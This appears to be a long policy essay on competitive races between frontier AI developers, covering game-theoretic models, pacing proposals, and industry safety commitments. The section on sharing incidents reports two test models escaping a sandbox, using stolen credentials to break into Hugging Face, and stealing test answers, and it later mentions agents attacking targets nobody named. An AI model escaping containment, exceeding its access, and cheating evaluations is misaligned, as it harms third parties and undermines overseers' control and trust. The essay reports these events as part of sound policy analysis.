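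The two-firm game exaggerates the effect by allowing only two levels of spending. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. A partial loss of the benefit is much more plausible. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, because it makes models more reliable and so may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Nobody knows how much of the safety gain this has offset.

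Subsidies for careful developers can also reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competition between developers who buy compute and other inputs. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. Under many assumptions it is better to subsidise the less careful developer, because a careful one won't give up as much safety to compete. Funders therefore can't assume that supporting the most responsible company makes the race safer when its rivals are almost as careful.

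### Newer models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. The results fall into the same three ranges as in the two-firm game. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing themselves can be an equilibrium, and when it is high, only pacing is.

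In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike the earlier ones, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about a close rival only to cut corners on safety, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish cheating. Real developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the case for openness looks stronger to me than the case for secrecy, at least until one company gets close to a decisive lead.

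Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay within the limits of safety can then advance more quickly. In Trager's model, a safety discovery can instead encourage recklessness, because it makes cutting corners less dangerous.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more competitors, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to be worth less than nothing. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a firm that quit would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some executives warn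 about the technology while spending billions on it.

In the model, a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to more safety. This works in the two-firm game at L = 150, where a rival that believes the commitment does best by matching it. At L = 50, the rival takes advantage of the commitment, and the careful firm's payoff falls from 30 to 10.5.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule capped the share of compute they could use for capability research at the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would slow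 down only partially, and the risk would fall much less.

Gan's model also compares slowing down with spending more. Racing labs put 5% of their compute into safety. Requiring them all to put in 25% while still racing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. That is discouraging for those who mainly want a higher safety share, but it partly reflects an assumption about returns. In the model, five times as much safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas extra months let that knowledge keep accumulating. Nobody has measured the real rate. Gan also took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is therefore more informative than the probabilities.

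In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition may lead firms to release systems too early, but that firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience.

These models all assume that companies calculate their interests fairly well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

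Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had expected more care at the higher risk. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, though that result was statistically weaker and depended on how the analysis was set up.

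These patterns came from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, after the planned tests had found nothing. The experiment also left out the shared disaster central to the models, since the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more alarming evidence of danger would be enough to make rivals careful, and seeing the other side act carefully may matter more.

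### Does safety sell?

Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety. In a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals copy it because they want the same staff, customers and public approval. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from hiring. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

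This is an argument that the payoffs in the two-firm game are wrong, because they leave out advantages that careful firms have. Those advantages wouldn't have to be very large to change the result. With L = 50, a firm that spends little on safety beats a careful one 80% of the time. If the careful firm's better recruits and more trusting customers lowered that to about 65%, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Below about 61%, each firm would do best to spend a lot on safety whatever its rival did.

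Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and the timing doesn't show what the others would have done without its example. Amodei's hiring story also comes from an interested party, and Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies.

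Anthropic's original policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused while others went ahead. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

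Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the honesty about what Anthropic can do alone, but worries that other companies will use the change to Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The race to the top probably works best for practices that job candidates and customers can see, such as a published policy. An engineer choosing between two job offers can read both companies' safety frameworks, but usually can't find out what share of compute their safety teams get or how long they tested a model before release. So the two companies may end up with similar frameworks but very different safety budgets.

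Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and sees the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead. Staying in the lead, however, speeds up the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to a less burdensome measure, admitting embedded evaluators, whether or not anyone else did. But he wrote that a more burdensome one, limiting the rate of progress, would require companies to coordinate.

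## What could developers agree to do about it?

Three obstacles limit safety spending. Developers may not know what is dangerous or which precautions work, they may doubt that rivals will be as careful as they are, and careful work may cost them money or put them behind their rivals. Proposals range from telling rivals about a dangerous fault to slowing down the whole field, and most address only one or two of these obstacles.

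### Sharing findings and incidents

The least demanding proposal is for developers to tell each other what goes wrong, mainly so that they learn about problems they would otherwise not know about. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why they might want to. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

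Other developers run similar tests, so they needed to know about this incident quickly. Amodei writes that similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so if both report everything they find, the careful one will seem more dangerous. A common rule about what to report would help a little, but it can't make a company monitor its agents more closely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quotes OpenAI as saying, after new reports of its agents misbehaving on the public internet, that it is "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. The company promised a framework within weeks. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, also called for international protocols for reporting incidents.

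Even if developers share information about new dangers, each company still has to spend its own staff time and compute to guard against them.

### Common tests

Developers could agree on a common testing standard, under which they would all run the same tests before a release and apply the same pass marks. Being able to compare results would reduce distrust between companies, and testing would put each company at less of a disadvantage because its rivals would lose the same few weeks. OpenAI said in September that it would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work with Appia, a standards effort intended to make practices such as risk assessment and incident response carry over between organisations and countries.

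A shared test is only as good as the science behind it. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes disputed judgement calls about which models to block as unavoidable for now, because researchers don't know how to assess the risks well enough. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test they know in advance, which raises the score without making the model much safer. Keeping some tests secret would help with that, but it wouldn't help when a new model can do something dangerous that nobody has written a test for.

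### Promises about spending

Developers could agree to spend a minimum share of their research compute on safety, such as 10%. Suppose one developer has 100 units of research compute, another has 40, and neither spends any on safety. The minimum would leave them with 90 and 36 units for other research, so the larger developer would still have 2.5 times as much. A minimum share is attractive because neither developer loses ground relative to the other. But the smaller developer would spend 4 units on safety and the larger one 10, even though their models may be about equally dangerous.

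Companies would also be tempted to agree on a minimum that most of them already meet. A 5% minimum would require no change from Anthropic if its estimate of 6% is typical. A higher minimum would give companies more reason to relabel other work as safety.

A matching commitment is a promise to raise safety investment that takes effect only if named rivals do the same. It mainly addresses distrust, because no firm has to go first. In the two-firm game with L = 50, a firm that is careful alone gets 10.5. A firm that offers a matching commitment to be careful gets 30 if its rival refuses and 45 if its rival accepts, so it loses nothing by offering.

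The effect of a conditional commitment depends heavily on what triggers it. If each company promises to act only after the others have, no company ever acts, so the promises have to take effect together on a fixed date. Requiring all five frontier developers to join lets any one of them block the commitment, while requiring only three lets the other two carry on as before and gain on the rest.

Each firm also has to keep its promise. With L = 50, a firm that secretly cuts corners gets 55.5 instead of 45. If auditors catch the cheating early enough for the rival to cut corners too, both firms get 30. Cheating then leaves a firm worse off on average if auditors catch it that early more than about 41% of the time, so imperfect auditing could be enough as long as it is quick.

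OpenAI already has something like a matching commitment in reverse. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than that developer, and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. The clause might discourage a rival from skimping on safeguards, since the rival would gain less from doing so, but it also means that a rival's carelessness could lead to weaker safeguards at OpenAI.

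### Pooling money and people

Safety research has a free-rider problem. If one company pays to develop a method for detecting deceptive models and publishes it, its rivals get the method for free. A pooled research fund would reduce this problem by collecting money from every developer and giving it to outside researchers.

At the rates given earlier, 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research budgets would come to about $385 million a year. That would pay for many researchers but little compute, so a fund is better suited to work that mainly needs people. The developers might also cut their own safety teams and point to their contributions, or steer grants away from questions that could embarrass them. Outside researchers also can't study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

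A joint laboratory would address that last problem. In a modest version, the developers would lend staff, compute and models to an institution that does only safety research, while they kept competing to build AI. They might hold back their best people and newest models for fear of leaking their methods.

A more ambitious laboratory would build the most advanced models itself, and its members would stop building their own. This would end the race between them and remove most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But it would give one organisation control of a very powerful technology, with no competitor to expose its mistakes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for keeping competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". The laboratory would also still be racing against any developer that stayed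 outside it.

### The promise in OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

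Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why this could work. In it, a leader only 0.1 ahead of the second team can have a 90% chance of causing a disaster. If the second team drops out and the third is 0.4 behind the leader, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.4 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If every rival had made the same promise, the leader could choose complete safety.

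The promise only works if the leader believes it, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close to success and careful enough to deserve help. Keeping the promise would also be much more expensive now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab, because it has since raised huge sums from investors.

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. This looks like the situation the clause was written for, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard. OpenAI could reply that it was ahead, or that no rival was careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said of the two that "neither company is acting responsibly". If that is right, the clause would not apply to either of them, which is a serious weakness in a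 promise that depends on another developer being careful.

### A pause after a failed test

A company that finds something dangerous in its own model has to choose between going ahead and losing time to its rivals. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, propose that the rivals should stop too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
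2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The paper gives four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop:

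- In the voluntary version, developers face public pressure to pause, but nobody can force them to.
- Developers could instead sign a contract that sets out when they must pause.
- They could all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law could require developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

The third step distinguishes this scheme from a company's own safety policy. If only the company that fails a test has to stop, it has a reason not to look very hard for danger. It loses much less by finding a danger and being honest about it if everyone else has to stop too. The contract and the law also reduce distrust.

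An agreement to pause when any developer's model fails a test creates some awkward incentives. A developer that has fallen behind may be happy to see the leader's work stop, while the leader may resent pausing because a careless rival's model failed. Reporting a failed test also reveals how capable a company's unreleased model is. A shared auditor could help by telling the other developers to pause without giving them the details. Alaga and Schuett thought competition law was an important obstacle to agreements like these.

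The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to tell when a trigger has been met. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, and according to Curi and colleagues it paused parts of its frontier development. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. His proposal is close to Alaga and Schuett's third step, except that nobody had agreed what the other companies should pause, or for how long.

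### Pacing, from July to September 2026

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position. Pacing seems different to him because development could speed up or slow down depending on how well society can cope.

The idea got wide support inside the companies before it had much detail. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a staff petition from July, eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development as a whole. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

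The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted the option later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge matters most if the companies are in an assurance game. The petition is weaker evidence about what the companies will do, since a chief scientist who wants to slow down may still lose the argument to the people who run the business.

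Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

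He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about how to control dangerous ones. Current models do these things often enough to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

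Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer admits outside assessors, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
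- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei published at 10 a.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

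Most of the problem lay in those details, and none of these short replies named a maximum speed, a date or a penalty. Altman did say that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes a fuller response in which Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. A developer could do all of this and still go quite fast.

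### OpenAI's position

OpenAI had raised the subject before Amodei's essay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader interventions are required. The promise has no threshold, so OpenAI alone decides when to withhold scaling.

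OpenAI said in a policy statement that month that it would push for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop, even if this slowed its own models. In July, Altman had already proposed an international forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he based the proposal partly on aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that enforcement was the open question.

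OpenAI wants to be able to slow down, but it also wants to build the technology that many supporters of pacing most want to slow. The first of the three goals it set out on 21 September includes building an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that makes recursive self-improvement possible, and working with it on alignment. OpenAI reasons that people may need such a system to solve alignment in time, and it wants to find ways for people to stay involved in the process.

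Developers have been slow to turn statements into terms. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will find pacing difficult and that agreement among all the frontier developers will be harder still. By 30 November, OpenAI was proposing limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A limit on speed would eventually allow any level of capability, whereas OpenAI's proposal implies that somebody will have to decide how far AI may surpass people.

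### Amodei's November essay

Amodei's second essay came out on the same day as OpenAI's statement. It sets out five principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes at length:

- Developers should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and should disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, should test and audit frontier models.
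- Every frontier developer should admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit should prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- Government should pace the frontier. As Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports, this would mean blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

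Amodei still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It would also test a 14-day version of the waiting period.

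Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. At $1 million each, 100 people would cost only about half a percent of Anthropic's yearly research budget. This probably understates the sacrifice, because their old teams lose experienced model builders who are hard to replace.

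Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how much these steps would slow AI progress. A 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For these estimates, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The 14-day version would delay those milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Putting off one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, although Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

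The last figure is so small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods. These are all medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty. Still, they suggest that the measure that got the headlines matters less than the short waiting period.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, Ortutay reports. The rise may have had little to do with safety, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. It is therefore weak evidence that investors thought a slowdown would not be ruinously expensive.

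### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates stop developers from going further until they pass, and speed limits cap how much progress they can make in a given period. An auditor would need to check something different for each.

Compute is the easiest to measure, but Leicht thinks limits on it are fairly easy to game. A company could, for example, record a capabilities experiment as safety research or as work for a customer. A safety gate is harder to evade by relabelling, but someone has to judge whether safety has improved enough to match a model's new abilities. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, and thinks Amodei is wrong to favour capability thresholds. I think Lifland has the stronger case for now, mainly because auditors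 can find miscounted chips more easily than they can settle an argument about whether a model is safe.

A developer might get around a waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself, because the rule Amodei proposes covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". Auditors would also have to check which model helped with each piece of research.

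Amodei's answer to most of this is to embed evaluators inside companies, where they can ask better questions than an outsider reading a company's reports. They would be least useful in the situation that worries people most, in which AI systems rapidly build their successors. Leicht points out that even evaluators inside a company may then struggle to tell whether the work is proceeding safely. That is an argument for slowing down before research becomes fully automated, while people can still follow it.

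### What about China?

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said that if Chinese developers overtook the United States, nothing else would matter.

Amodei concedes that if democracies slowed down on their own by more than the American lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This is a problem for his own argument, because he hopes to gain an extra year or two, and American companies would rarely gain more than a year even if they used up their whole lead.

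One reply is to lengthen the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees other ways to restrain China and supports three bills to that end, including one on chip security. Another reply is to include China. Amodei's third step is global coordination, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on the July petition that pacing works only if it is done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

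Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. But China might use the pause to catch up while it negotiated.

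The objection is strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but much weaker against the measures being proposed. A waiting period that delays the main milestones by 2 to 5 months would just fit within a lead as short as six months, though it would leave little room for anything else.

### Sacks's challenge

On the night of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to voluntarily limit the pace of frontier AI development without waiting for government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that failing to do so would show that their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture here means companies shaping rules to suit themselves, for instance by making it hard for smaller rivals to compete.

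Conservatives aren't the only ones who are suspicious. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted in the same week that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Berkowitz suggests that embracing safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The companies can reasonably answer that they face a collective action problem. A firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. In the two-firm game, being careful alone lowered a firm's payoff and barely reduced the danger, so refusing to go first is poor evidence of bad faith. Sacks could reply that the companies might slow down together without a law, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

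This defence has limits, because it would excuse a company that never did anything. Some measures demand little enough that a company can take them alone, and a sincere company should take those first. By this standard, Anthropic has partly met the challenge with its evaluators, its 14-day trial and the staff it moved. The six-week delay to its next model is harder to judge. Amodei calls it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but by Lifland's estimate it barely postpones the danger. A better test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its progress on safety justifies starting the training run, perhaps with a rival's newer model already on sale.

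## What have developers agreed so far, and have they done it?

Frontier developers have signed several joint promises on safety since 2023 and have kept some of them fairly well. None of the agreements below binds a company to spend a specific amount of money, staff time or compute on safety, though a few come close in their wording.

| Agreement | Frontier developers taking part | Nearest thing to a duty to spend |
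|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI; Meta from 2024 | Members pay to run the body |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | To "invest in" security |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | All five | To assign "sufficient resources" |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | To allocate appropriate staff, money and compute |
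| White House Accord, September 2026 | All five | To have a safety team and an auditor, of no stated size |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None announced |

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

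The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit industry body. Its member companies fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. This makes it a convenient place to compare methods, but it is unlikely to discipline a member, since the members would have to agree to it. The Forum lists five areas of work: biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks. It publishes briefs and technical reports on these subjects. A company with a small safety team might save months by reading them, but no company has to follow them.

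In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws that could make a model unsafe, threats such as attempts to break in or to misuse a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member finds that its model can help an amateur through a difficult step in making a pathogen, for example, it has an agreed way to warn the others before their models reach the same level. Members share this information privately, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they share it or how much they hold back.

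A company also can't tell other developers about a problem it hasn't noticed. More spending on monitoring might have helped OpenAI link the Hugging Face break-in to its own models sooner, but faster sharing between developers would not have.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund is the only part of these arrangements that pools money. The founding members and several philanthropic donors started it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, to pay independent researchers for work such as new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on research and development about every four and a half hours. The same amount is less than 3% of what Anthropic and OpenAI would raise in a year by contributing 1% of their research budgets. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can still matter a lot to a university group, but the fund is too small to change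 how much the industry as a whole spends on safety, and Forum membership doesn't commit a company to enlarging it.

### A standards body without the government

In September 2026, three of the Forum's founders were planning a new standards body with more authority, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

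The companies modeled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The working group had already considered several well-known people for chief executive, but nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

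The companies originally wanted the federal government to oversee the body. They went ahead without it after a draft executive order stalled because it didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. This is some evidence against the suspicion that they chose self-regulation to avoid supervision. They may still have wanted a federal overseer for selfish reasons, such as having its rules apply to competitors too.

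Without the government, the plan is weaker in two ways. A company can leave a purely private body whenever its rules become expensive, unless customers or insurers require membership. Meta and SpaceX are also not among the three companies backing the plan, so members could fall behind them if the Authority required much extra testing.

Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in the same week as the plan, and that Bill Gates had just said self-regulation was not enough. The Authority could still be useful if it wrote demanding standards that a legislature later adopted. Until it publishes standards, no one can know whether members would have to spend more than they do now.

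### The White House commitments of July 2023

The promise to join a forum was part of a set of eight that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden administration. Nine more companies signed later, including Nvidia and Apple. The signatories agreed to:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, with both internal and outside testers
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
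- invest in protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with major social problems

Two of these promises, to invest in security and to prioritize research, would be hard to keep without committing resources. But a company that hired one more security engineer could truthfully say it had invested. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and the companies said they would keep them until laws covered much the same issues.

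In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises to score all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that promise, which implies that the other five averaged about 54%.

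These grades measure disclosure, so they may be unfair to a company that does good work without publishing it. That matters most for security, where firms have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Still, a company could disclose how many people work on protecting its weights, or that an outside firm had tested its defences, without helping a thief much. The poor result also fits the earlier point that a race to the top does little for practices that job candidates and customers can't see.

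OpenAI's high score shows that the commitments have little to do with how much a company spends on safety. Its promise of compute to the Superalignment team was not one of the eight commitments, so breaking that promise would not have lowered its score.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. All five of today's frontier developers were among the original signatories, as was the Chinese developer Zhipu. The group was broader than the White House one, which included neither xAI nor any Chinese company.

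Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't do so. The companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to meeting these commitments.

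According to the evaluation group METR, twelve of the 20 had published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit. All five frontier developers were among the twelve, though xAI had published only a draft. xAI said it would revise the draft within three months but missed that deadline in May. It released its Grok 4 model in July, before publishing the finished framework in August.

Most signatories did roughly what they had promised, which is one of the better records for a voluntary agreement in this field. But publishing a document is easy, and the documents vary in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would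 still have scored only 52%.

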